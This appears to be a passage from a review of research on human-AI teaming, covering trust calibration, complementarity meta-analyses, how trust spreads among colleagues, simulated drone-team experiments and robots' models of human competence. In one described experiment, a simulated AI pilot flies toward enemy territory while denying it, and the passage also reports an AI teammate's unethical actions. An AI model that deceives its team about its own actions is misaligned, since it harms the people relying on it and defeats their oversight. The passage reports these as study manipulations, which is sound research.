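
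### Quiz players who choose when to use an AI

Experts who know their subject and care about winning may do better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. Players decided both whether to let an AI act without seeing its answer first and whether to adopt an answer after seeing it. Most experiments study these decisions separately.

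The first decision came up on questions where any player, human or AI, could interrupt to answer. After a wrong answer, the whole team could no longer answer that question and could lose points, so a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One AI interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

Muting helped eight of the nine teams. The researchers estimate that these eight together gained 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have brought. But only 9% of the decisions came at the best time. Teams muted the AI too late 73% of the time, often after it had lost them points, and too early 18% of the time, by about ten questions on average. Teams have to decide whether to mute the AI based on its record and the topic, because they can't yet see the answer.

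The second decision came up on bonus questions. The people first agreed on an answer by themselves, then saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. Their first answer was right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random from the two and 81.7% for the final answer. On 81.2% of questions, the people's first answer or at least one AI's answer had been right, so the teams gained nearly as much as they would have by choosing a correct answer whenever there was one. Sometimes they also found an answer that neither they nor the AIs had suggested.

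Several conditions made this easier than reading a knee scan. The question writers had combined things that people find hard with things that AI finds hard. Experts can often recognize an answer they couldn't recall, but a "yes" or "no" gives them nothing to recognize. The players also had two AIs and could see whether the AIs agreed. When players revised an answer with AI help, agreement between the AIs was the main reason a little over half the time, and those revisions were always right. When players went by the confidence scores instead, they were right only 52% of the time.

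Agreement could also mislead players. Gor and colleagues found that when one AI confirmed the players' wrong answer, the players failed to switch to the right one in about 61% of the cases where they could have. But they quickly got better at choosing between the two AIs when these disagreed, and their rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds of a tournament.

### Whether teams beat their better member

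Complementarity of this kind is not typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

People working with an AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task probably isn't.

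Whether the person or the AI was better alone made an even bigger difference. The team beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

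The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but a preference for one's own answer could produce the same pattern. In the earlier example, the AI is 80% accurate and the person is 75% accurate. If the person keeps their own answer in 70% of disagreements, about as often as in several of the clinical studies, and chooses which ones at random, the team is 76.5% accurate. If the two accuracies are swapped, the team is 78.5% accurate. If some skill at judging individual cases then adds 2.5 points to each result, the first team reaches 79%, one point below its AI, and the second reaches 81%, one point above its human member, even though both people are equally good at spotting the AI's mistakes.

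The problem persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, limited a new meta-analysis to generative AI and used AI agents to find and read the papers. Its 1,955 results from 420 papers show nearly the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 when the experiments with the most unusual results are excluded.

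Teams did better in this analysis when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The analysis covered many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the link is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because dividing work by type is much less demanding for people than judging each answer. They only have to know which types of task the AI is good at, so calibrated trust in the AI on each type directly helps the team.

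### Learning from feedback

The experiments may also underestimate what people can do, because participants seldom get a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session of 30 trials with no practice, and never told participants whether an answer was right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

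The team did slightly better than its better member when people got feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a gain when people also got feedback (g = 0.30) and a loss when they did not (g = −0.31). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable they are. This would fit the earlier finding that explanations for wrong answers can be just as convincing as those for right ones.

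The evidence for the gain is weak, because it comes from only 24 results and the 95% interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned whether people got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks on which people are better than the AI. But when the researchers checked a dozen other study characteristics one at a time, the direction of the result stayed the same.

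Feedback doesn't guarantee complementarity either. Participants in the studies by Love and colleagues and Zonca and colleagues saw the right answer after every trial, and still did worse than their most accurate advisers. In three studies with suitable data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to side with a better AI only when there were informative signs to learn from. This brings the team up to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, people also need to learn where it fails. A direct test would give feedback to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two groups on their last trials, not on their average over the whole session.

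### When the AI is better on nearly every case

As AI improves, people have less to add. Suppose the AI in the example gets 98% of the questions right instead of 80%, and the person still gets 75%. If the person always chose the right answer when the two disagreed, the team would score 99.5%, only 1.5 points more than by always accepting the AI's answer. But the person is right in just 6% of the disagreements. If the person overrules the AI in only one in ten of these, chosen at random, the team loses 2.3 points, more than perfect choice could gain. The team's result then depends almost entirely on the person's average trust in the AI, because someone who correctly believes that the AI is far better will leave its answers alone.

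Some medical studies have found no clear advantage for physicians working with AI over the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians scored 29.0 alone and 33.6 with the AI, which scored 33.8 by itself, but the study used only five cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable one.

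A person can still contribute where the AI is not clearly better. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care. About 85% of the AI drafts revised by physicians scored at least 4, compared with 65% of texts by physicians alone and 53% of texts by the AI alone. A physician revising a draft can combine the best parts of the AI's work and their own instead of having to choose between two complete answers.

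Resolution, the ability to tell when an AI is more likely to be wrong, is somewhat useful even when the AI is right 98% of the time. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but one of the two mistakes in a hundred might kill a patient. Mistakes also cluster in certain kinds of task. Kelly and colleagues found that current models fail much more often on images than on mathematics, so a person who knows this can save time by checking the images and skipping the rest, even when doing so barely changes the team's accuracy.

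A good average is also weak evidence of how well an AI performs at a particular hospital or for a particular group of patients. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them image-based explanations did not significantly protect them. Someone who had learned to accept an excellent AI's answers would be especially vulnerable if it started to fail in this way, so a team needs some independent checks on whether the AI still deserves its trust.

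### Objections to calibrated trust as a goal

Every result so far comes from tasks in which someone could judge how good an answer was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions aren't like this. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the fog with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool was well placed, but the decision went badly because the length of the path was not the main problem. Waiting, turning back or calling a more experienced hiker might have been better.

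Decision theorists call a problem "small-world" if the options, possible outcomes and goals are known, and "large-world" if they are not. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a goal for small-world problems, but they say large-world problems don't meet the conditions it requires. Often nobody can establish which answer was correct. The AI may also change what the user wants, and with it the standard for judging the AI. Asking only whether to trust a recommendation can also distract people from asking whether they are solving the right problem. Benk and Sokol would rather have people and AI work out together what the goals and options are and how to decide.

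One reply is that calibrated trust already covers the hiker, who could trust the tool completely about distances and not at all about safety in a storm. This is the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. It answers the example but not the whole objection. If someone asks an AI whether to change careers, there may never be a right answer to compare its advice with, so no one can say how much trust it deserves.

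Another reply is that researchers only need a more precise definition of appropriate reliance, such as the one by Guo and colleagues. Benk and Sokol answer that this definition works only once the problem is settled, because it requires a known payoff for every outcome. They are right, but their own proposal has a similar difficulty. They want to judge a decision by how people made it as well as how it turned out, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. They also offer no experiment in which their approach led to better decisions. Their argument is a good reason not to apply calibration scores to open-ended advice, but it doesn't undermine those scores for diagnoses or code that someone can check.

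Chiou and Lee make a different objection in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*. They argue that giving people information to calibrate their trust will not be enough for successful teamwork in the long run, because in complex work people never have all the information they need, the situation keeps changing, and more information can overwhelm them. They want designers to also consider responsivity, the ability to anticipate what a partner needs and respond usefully as circumstances change. A system that always answers correctly within a second might be reliable and still be a bad teammate if it keeps interrupting people at critical moments.

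They propose five criteria for a responsive machine. It should have the resources for its task and report when it doesn't, anticipate what its human partner needs or has missed, make clear who is doing what, detect changes in its surroundings, and put the team's shared goals ahead of an individual's.

The main weakness of this view is that no one can test it yet. Chiou and Lee acknowledge that responsivity has no established measure, and they are still developing one. Responsivity also can't replace calibrated trust. If a machine responded attentively and at the right time but was wrong, it would do more damage the more people trusted it. Their first criterion requires the machine to signal when it can't do a task as expected, which helps only if people then rely on it less for that task.

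It therefore seems better to treat calibrated trust as one requirement among several. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside team composition, shared mental models, training and task structure. Even a radiologist who knows exactly how accurate an AI is needs some sign of which scans it has misread, and enough time to recheck them.

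## Trust in teams with several people and an AI member

A radiologist who works alone with an AI learns how good it is mainly from its record. If six radiologists share the AI, a new colleague may hear their opinions of it before using it. The six may also disagree about how good it is, and may start asking it questions they used to ask each other.

### How opinions of an AI spread

The National Academies expect reputation and gossip to matter more for trust as AI systems take on roles of their own. *You, Me, and the AI* proposes that someone's trust in an AI teammate depends partly on how trustworthy a human teammate considers it and whether that teammate relies on it.

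Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the Beta model of trust, a / (a + b), to include what teammates say. The running totals of good experience (a) and bad experience (b) now also change when a teammate reports how much they trust the robot:

- if the teammate's trust is higher than the person's own, a increases by g × (trust in the teammate) × (difference between the two ratings)
- if it is lower, b increases by h × (trust in the teammate) × (difference between the two ratings)

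g and h describe how strongly this person reacts to good and bad reports. Suppose Maria's totals for a drone are a = 6 and b = 4, so her trust in it is 0.60, and both g and h are 10. Tom, whom she trusts at 0.80, rates the drone at 0.90. Her a increases by 10 × 0.80 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 2.4, and her trust in the drone rises to 8.4/12.4, or 0.68. If she trusted Tom at only 0.20, her trust in the drone would rise to 0.62. If she trusted him at 0.80 and he rated the drone at 0.30, her trust in the drone would fall to 0.48.

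To test the model, the researchers had 15 pairs of people search for threats with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, chosen at random. They then rated that drone, saw their partner's rating of the other, and rated the other as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version that left out the partner's reports had errors of 0.085 and 0.107.

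The comparison favors the full model because the simpler version can't change its prediction for a drone while the partner is using it. The researchers also fitted and tested both versions on the same ratings, which helps the version with more parameters. Participants who had just seen their partner's rating may also have felt they were supposed to use it. The experiment makes it plausible that people learn from such reports, but doesn't show how much weight they would give them in a normal conversation.

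Learning about an AI this way can go wrong even if everyone is honest. In the model, Tom's rating of 0.90 has the same effect whether he has used the drone once or fifty times. Maria may also take Tom's praise of the drone as new evidence, even if he thinks highly of it mainly because she praised it last week.

Colleagues can avoid both problems by sharing their records instead of their ratings. Suppose Maria has seen the drone get 7 of 10 cases right, and Tom has seen it get 27 of 30 other cases of the same kind right. Under the counting rule, her estimate is 8/12, or 67%, and his is 28/32, or 88%. If they combine their cases, both get 35/42, or 83%.

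People may also give an opinion more weight because of who holds it. *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined how trust and distrust spread through interviews with 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI. In a separate study of connected teams, Duan and colleagues found that people put more trust in someone spreading trust or distrust when that person belonged to their own group. Someone on another team may have used the AI far more, so discounting their opinion can mean losing the best evidence available.

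### The synthetic pilot

Researchers at Arizona State University and their colleagues have studied three-member teams in a simulator, where each team photographs targets from a remotely piloted aircraft. The navigator plans the route and sends the pilot the speed and altitude limits for each target. The pilot flies the aircraft and agrees on a speed and altitude with the photographer, who adjusts the camera, takes the picture and reports whether it is good. They communicate by text chat, and each needs information that the others have.

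In the experiments on trust, participants played the navigator and the photographer. The researchers told them that the pilot was a synthetic agent, but the pilot was a trained experimenter in another room, following a script with a limited vocabulary. This "Wizard of Oz" method let the researchers make the agent fail whenever they wanted.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, used this method to study whether better teams trust their AI teammate more. An earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), gives the details. Twenty-two teams flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. The researchers introduced three kinds of failure, each of which teams had to overcome within a time limit. In an automation failure, a display stopped showing flight information,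 and the team had to share that information by chat. In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or moved on too early, and the others had to keep sending it the right information. In a cyberattack, the pilot flew toward enemy territory while denying it, and someone had to alert intelligence. Teams overcame about 65% of the first two kinds of failure, but only 41% of teams overcame the cyberattack.

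After each session, participants answered 25 questions about trust on a five-point scale. The researchers sorted the teams into low, medium and high performers based on mission scores, how efficiently they photographed targets and how many failures they overcame.

McNeese and colleagues report that low-performing teams trusted the pilot less than the others did, but the figures in the conference paper only weakly support this. Averaged over all the questions, trust did not differ measurably between the three groups. The groups did differ on one question about the pilot, whether people would tell it about their own mistakes. Low performers averaged 3.3, medium performers 4.4 and high performers 3.8, and the paper marks only the gap between low and medium as statistically significant. Trust between the two people differed on more questions. For example, low performers were much more likely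 than high performers to wish they could keep an eye on their human teammate (4.0 against 2.5).

Even a clear link wouldn't show that low trust makes teams perform badly. The pilot followed the same script with every team, but teams that failed to work around its mistakes lost more photographs. People tend to trust a machine less when its mistake does harm, so poor results could have lowered trust.

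Trust in the pilot also fell between the two sessions, from 4.1 to 3.5, in teams at all levels of performance. The timing of the cyberattack may explain part of the drop. The attack came in the last ten minutes of the last mission, so people answered the second questionnaire soon after the pilot had flown off course and given false information about it. Lower trust was probably better calibrated for anyone who had noticed this.

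The researchers averaged the navigator's and the photographer's answers, which hides disagreement between them. If one person answers 5 and the other 1, the team gets the same score as one in which both answer 3. But the first team may argue about whether to keep explaining something to the pilot or give up. The averages can't show whether such disagreement hurts performance.

People can lose trust in an AI teammate without losing trust in their human teammates. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, an AI's unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust in it, but by the third mission that trust had returned to its level in the first. Trust in the human teammate was mostly unaffected, and neither kind of trust was significantly related to how well individuals performed.

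### Training people to work with a fallible pilot

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested whether training could prepare people for such failures. They used the same simulator with 30 new teams, again with an experimenter as the pilot. They assigned ten teams to each of three kinds of training, all with about 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission.

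Control training covered the basic tasks. Coordination training also encouraged people to share essential information, and the pilot demonstrated this in the practice mission by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60. Calibration training warned people that the pilot was "still in development" and made mistakes. During practice, the pilot responded slowly, and a researcher told participants to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

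All the teams then flew five missions, with two failures in each mission after the first. The researchers expected coordination training to help with automation failures, in which people had to pass on missing information, and calibration training to help with autonomy failures, in which they had to recognize that the pilot was wrong and keep correcting it.

Neither prediction held. Teams with coordination training overcame more autonomy failures than the control group, but not more automation failures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that automation failures required people to find new routes for information, such as sending a message through a third teammate, which they had not practiced. Calibration training did not help teams overcome either kind of failure.

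Coordination training also changed how people communicated. The researchers divided how often people offered information by how often they asked for it. A higher ratio suggests that members anticipate what others need. Teams given coordination training had a higher ratio than teams given either of the other two kinds, and they also photographed targets more efficiently than the control group.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the improvement to entrainment, in which people pick up the timing and content of a teammate's communication. In an earlier experiment, a real software pilot with limited communication skills appeared to have the opposite effect. But the slides in the new experiment had also told people to share information, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from the pilot's example.

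After the last mission, teams that had received calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than the other two groups did, and their reported trust had not fallen significantly since the first mission. But a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity showed no significant difference between the groups.

It isn't clear that this training calibrated anyone's trust. All three groups worked with a pilot that failed in the same ways, and nobody established how much trust it deserved. The training was supposed to lower expectations, but the researchers report a difference between the groups only after the last mission, when trust was higher in the group they had warned. Perhaps that group had expected failures and correctly saw no reason to lower their trust. Or the warning may have led them to excuse failures that should have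 lowered it.

The simulator also gave people little chance to benefit from calibrated trust. As Johnson and colleagues point out, only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so the others had to keep working with the pilot or give up. A better test would let the team take over the controls for some penalty, so that people who knew when the pilot was likely to fail could use that knowledge.

### When to ask the AI and when to ask a colleague

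If an AI has knowledge of its own, people need to include it in their transactive memory of who knows what. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a theory by Hopf and colleagues that people do this once the AI has shown enough mastery of a task, especially if the task is complex and requires a lot of knowledge. In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) write that clinicians need to know when to trust the AI's output, and that useful information may never come up if nobody knows to ask for it. They recommend telling clinical teams about the AI's role and known limitations before a training exercise, which is similar to naming the experts in the murder-mystery experiments.

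Bienefeld and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive-care physicians and nurses working in teams with an AI in a simulated clinical environment. Getting information from the AI was associated with proposing new hypotheses and speaking up, but only in higher-performing teams. Getting information from human teammates was associated with fewer new hypotheses and less speaking up, regardless of team performance.

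Good teams may know how to use an AI. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* cites Bienefeld and colleagues, who emphasize that an AI can hold more knowledge than any person, and that people must understand where this knowledge comes from to trust it appropriately. A nurse who gets a possible diagnosis from the AI may also feel more confident contradicting a physician.

But the study was observational, so the causes could run the other way. A team that already has a new hypothesis may consult the AI to check it. Members of a stuck team may ask one another more questions, which would make asking colleagues look harmful when it is only a sign of difficulty. To find out whether consulting the AI helps, researchers would have to randomly assign both stronger and weaker teams to work with or without it.

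In doctoral research titled *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, Larson (2021) studied what happens when an AI joins an existing team. In a laboratory experiment, 149 people in 63 teams worked on problem-solving and creative tasks, first by themselves and then for two more rounds with an AI called Vero. A person again played the AI's part. Larson randomly assigned each team a version of Vero that helped with the task, with teamwork, or with both.

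People's expectations of an AI teammate influenced how they fitted Vero into the team's transactive memory (its shared understanding of who knows what), and how well they did this affected communication. Teams preferred the versions of Vero that helped with the task, but they did not mind it helping with teamwork as long as it also did some of the work. The students in the five-week study *Out of sync* likewise preferred an agent that challenged them to one that encouraged them.

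Because Vero's versions were assigned at random, the differences between them are fairly good evidence of what people want from an AI newcomer. The experiment is weaker evidence of how adding an AI affects a team, because every team worked first without Vero and then with it, so any change between the rounds could be due to practice. A comparison group that gained a human newcomer instead would also show which reactions are specific to an AI.

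People may judge a new AI teammate by its warmth as well as its skills. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues report in *Social perception in Human-AI teams* that perceived warmth and competence both predicted how receptive people were to an AI teammate, including whether they used its knowledge. A team could therefore underuse a competent AI because it seems cold.

### How an AI changes conversation among people

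An AI that joins a conversation can change how people talk to each other. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) describes how Nia Nixon and colleagues tested this in a randomized experiment. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI, and 17 had three students. Each team spent 18 minutes in a text chat discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and now outdated Google model, instructed to act as a peer called "Clever Lamarr".

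The AI talked more than anyone else in its teams, but its messages contained the least new information. Students in these teams responded less to one another than students in the all-human teams, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

Part of the difference may come from the number of people. A student in an all-human team had two other students to talk to, while a student with the AI had only one. Graffius notes that the researchers used measures for each student to reduce this problem, but smaller groups of people behave differently anyway. He also notes that the researchers did not experimentally vary how much the AI talked and had no strong measure of decision quality. A useful comparison would add a human teammate who followed a script, talked as much as the AI and contributed equally little. If students reacted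 the same way, the cause would be the talking rather than the speaker being an AI.

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people in teams with an AI member spoke less often and more briefly than people in all-human teams, and the AI spoke more than its human teammates. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) found in *Read the Room or Lead the Room* that a GPT-4 teammate often led the group's thinking.

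This matters for calibration because people who talk less have fewer chances to share what they have noticed about the AI. If one person has noticed that it invents sources, the others may not find out. But the result probably depends on how the AI behaves. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, teams shared more information after training with a pilot that shared it early, although the pilot's example was only part of that training.

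### A model of long-term decline

An AI could also weaken a team by making each member more self-sufficient. Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis explored this possibility in *AI-human learning systems* (2025), using a computer simulation of how people, teams and an AI learn over five years. The simulation produced a rise and fall that nobody has observed in real teams.

*AI: Not Always a Team Player*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that under typical settings, the AI at first helped both individuals and teams learn, and productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level. Productivity began to fall after six months, and three years later it was three times the starting level, about 75% below the peak.

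The main cause in the model was a failure to communicate. With the AI's help, people became better at their own jobs and more specialized, until they had trouble explaining their work to one another. After five weeks, the team was losing shared knowledge faster than it was building it. Because individuals learn partly from what the team knows, their own learning eventually slowed too. In terms of transactive memory, specialization increased while coordination got worse.

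If the model's assumptions hold, a large early gain can come before a decline, but the figures of 12.5 and 75% depend on the numbers the researchers chose. The simulated team was still three times as productive at the end as at the start, so the fall from the peak doesn't mean it would have been better off without AI. A real team might notice the problem and respond by holding more meetings or rotating duties, both of which Anderson mentions.

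Researchers could test the prediction by following real teams for several years and regularly asking members who knows what and what their colleagues are working on. If the model is right, the answers should become less accurate while productivity is still rising. A study as short as *Out of sync* would end at about the time shared knowledge begins to decline in the model, months before productivity does.

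## How a machine can estimate a human teammate's competence

An AI teammate that hands work to people also needs to estimate what each person is good at. Suppose a warehouse robot has to decide whether to lift a heavy box or leave it to a coworker. The robot can use two estimates: how likely the coworker is to lift the box safely, which depends on their competence, and whether they would let the robot lift it without stepping in, which depends on how much they trust the robot. Competence doesn't determine trust, so a coworker who often drops boxes may still insist on doing all the lifting.

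*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that proposed such models and tested them in experiments. In the review, "artificial trust" is a robot's estimate of how far it can rely on a person, and "natural trust" is its estimate of how far that person trusts it. In one example, a robot helps someone set a table. If the person often drops dishes, the robot can offer to carry the dishes and suggest that the person fetch the cutlery. The robot can make this plan using artificial trust alone, but it would need natural trust to predict whether the person will accept it.

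### From a task's requirements to a choice

*Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) presents a rule that uses artificial trust to divide work between people and robots. It builds on an earlier trust model that Azevedo-Sa and colleagues called "bi-directional" because it can represent either a person's trust in a robot or a robot's trust in a person.

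The robot starts with a description of how much of each capability the task requires, on a scale from 0 to 1. For sorting boxes, the capabilities might be lifting and recognition. A heavy box with a clear label requires a lot of lifting ability and little recognition ability.

The robot also has a belief about the person. For each capability, it keeps a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, and treats every level between them as equally likely. With a new teammate, ℓ is 0 and u is 1. If a task requires level r of a capability, the probability that the person has enough of it is

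- 1 if r is at or below ℓ
- (u − r) / (u − ℓ) if r is between ℓ and u
- 0 if r is at or above u

The robot multiplies these probabilities across capabilities, which assumes that the capabilities are independent. The product is its artificial trust in the person for that task. It then calculates an expected reward for each team member:

expected reward = probability of success × reward for success − cost of that member's time

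The task goes to whoever has the higher expected reward. The robot applies the same formula to itself. Ali and colleagues assume it knows its own capabilities exactly, although real machines often assess themselves poorly.

Suppose a correctly sorted box is worth 10 points, with 3 points deducted per box for the worker's time and 1 for the robot's. The robot has a lifting level of 0.7 and a recognition level of 0.4. It estimates the worker's lifting level at between 0.4 and 0.8 and their recognition level at between 0.6 and 0.9.

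| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting required | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Recognition required | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability that the worker succeeds | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5 |
| Probability that the robot succeeds | 1 | 0 |
| Expected reward if the worker does it | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Expected reward if the robot does it | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The robot takes box A because its time is less valuable than the worker's, even though it is certain the worker could handle the box. It gives box B to the worker, who has only a 50% chance of succeeding, because the robot can't read the label.

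After the worker tries box B, the robot updates its belief, most simply by moving one bound to the level the task required. If the worker succeeds, the lower bounds rise to 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for recognition, and the robot's trust in the worker for another box like B rises from 50% to 100%. That is a lot to conclude from one box, and the counting rule from the section on human teams would raise a 50% estimate only to 67%.

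If the worker fails, the upper bounds fall to 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for recognition. The worker may only have misread the label, but the robot will no longer give them anything heavier, so it won't see the successes that would correct its mistake. Ali and colleagues' actual method is less abrupt because it fits the bounds to the share of successes so far at each level of difficulty. But they warn that an early failure can still push the estimate too low, after which the person may stop getting the tasks that would raise it, and that a single failure still doesn't reveal which capability was lacking.

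Ali and colleagues tested their method on a simulated person and robot in ten runs of 500 tasks each. The team completed 80% of the tasks successfully when the robot already knew the person's capabilities, 77% when it had to learn them along the way, and 66% when tasks were assigned at random. For each capability, the distances of the two bounds from the person's true level added up to 1 at the start. This total typically fell to about 0.5 after the person had done five tasks, 0.25 after ten and just under 0.14 after twenty.

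They also report that their method earned a higher total reward than an older allocation method (47% of the maximum, against 38%), but this advantage depends on how they calculated the reward. The older method discards tasks that neither member can do. The researchers penalized it for these tasks as if someone had tried them, and applied the person's higher penalty to about half of them. If discarding a task had carried no penalty, the older method might well have earned the higher reward.

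Good task allocation may matter more in larger teams. *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) compared several trust models with a method that ignored trust, and found that using trust generally led to better results in teams of ten people and ten robots than in smaller teams. A larger team gives the system more members to choose from, but fewer observations of each member for the same amount of work.

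### The ladder of trust

A capable person may still not do the task. *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, by Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, therefore defines trustworthiness as a combination of whether someone will do a task and whether they can. Suppose one nurse has a 95% chance of completing a task correctly if she starts it, but only a 60% chance of getting to it in time. Another has a 70% chance of completing it correctly and a 95% chance of getting to it in time. Multiplying each nurse's two chances gives 57% for the first and 67% for the second, so the less skilled nurse is the better choice. If the first nurse doesn't get to the task, a machine that only records "not completed" would wrongly lower its estimate of her skill.

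*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each member of a team, human or robot, keep three running estimates of every other member. Capability is whether the teammate is right for the task. Predictability is how likely they are to succeed, given where they are and what else is happening. Integrity is whether their actions support the team and respect its principles. As these estimates change, teammates move up or down a "ladder of trust", and a mission can proceed once they reach the level it requires.

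Hunt and colleagues judge the integrity of each action separately, which makes it easier to take circumstances into account, and they treat a teammate's reputation as the history of these judgments. In a simulated maze from related work by Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2023), some agents can collect tokens or free teammates from traps. Collecting a token harms nobody when everyone is free, but it counts against an agent when a teammate is trapped.

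Baber and colleagues use the ladder to assign tasks. If the most suitable member for a job has a low trust rating, the team might choose the next most suitable one, as long as that member is likely to act within moral and legal limits. This makes sense when the low rating is based on good evidence. But Baber and colleagues combine the three estimates into one score, which can hide the reason for a low rating. Someone who lacks a skill may need training, while someone who ignores teammates in trouble needs a different response.

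The ladder covers more of what people consider when they judge a teammate than the formula used by Ali and colleagues, but there is less evidence that it works. The maze simulation showed that the combined score rises and falls during a mission, as the researchers had assumed. Hunt and colleagues also planned an experiment in which people would search an area with wheeled robots, but their paper reports no results from it.

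### Learning which cases to hand over

Unlike both of these approaches, learned delegation doesn't require someone to decide in advance which capabilities or goals matter. Developers train one model to answer cases and another to decide, for each case, whether to use the first model's answer or ask a person. The delegating model learns from past cases for which developers have both the person's answer and the correct one. Online platforms often divide content moderation this way, with a model removing obviously prohibited posts and people judging the ambiguous ones.

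To make as few mistakes as possible, the system should ask the person whenever

probability that the person is right on this case > the machine's confidence in its own best answer

A person's accuracy on a single case is hard to estimate because the person has usually never seen that exact case. The delegating model has to rely on how the person did on a group of similar cases. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proved that the delegating model chooses as well as possible only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the machine is better.

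Suppose a machine that diagnoses skin lesions is right 80% of the time on every type of lesion and reports 80% confidence. It works with either a general practitioner or a specialist.

| Type of lesion | Share of cases | General practitioner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 50% | 90% right | 95% right |
| Light, on the hands | 25% | 60% right | 90% right |
| Light, elsewhere | 25% | 60% right | 50% right |

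With the general practitioner, the delegating model only has to sort lesions by color. It sends the dark ones to the doctor and leaves the light ones to the machine, and the team gets 85% right, which is the best it can do. If the model sorts only by color with the specialist, it leaves all the light lesions to the machine, because she is right on only 70% of them overall. The team then gets 87.5% right, but it could have reached 90% if the model had also used location and sent her the light lesions on the hands.

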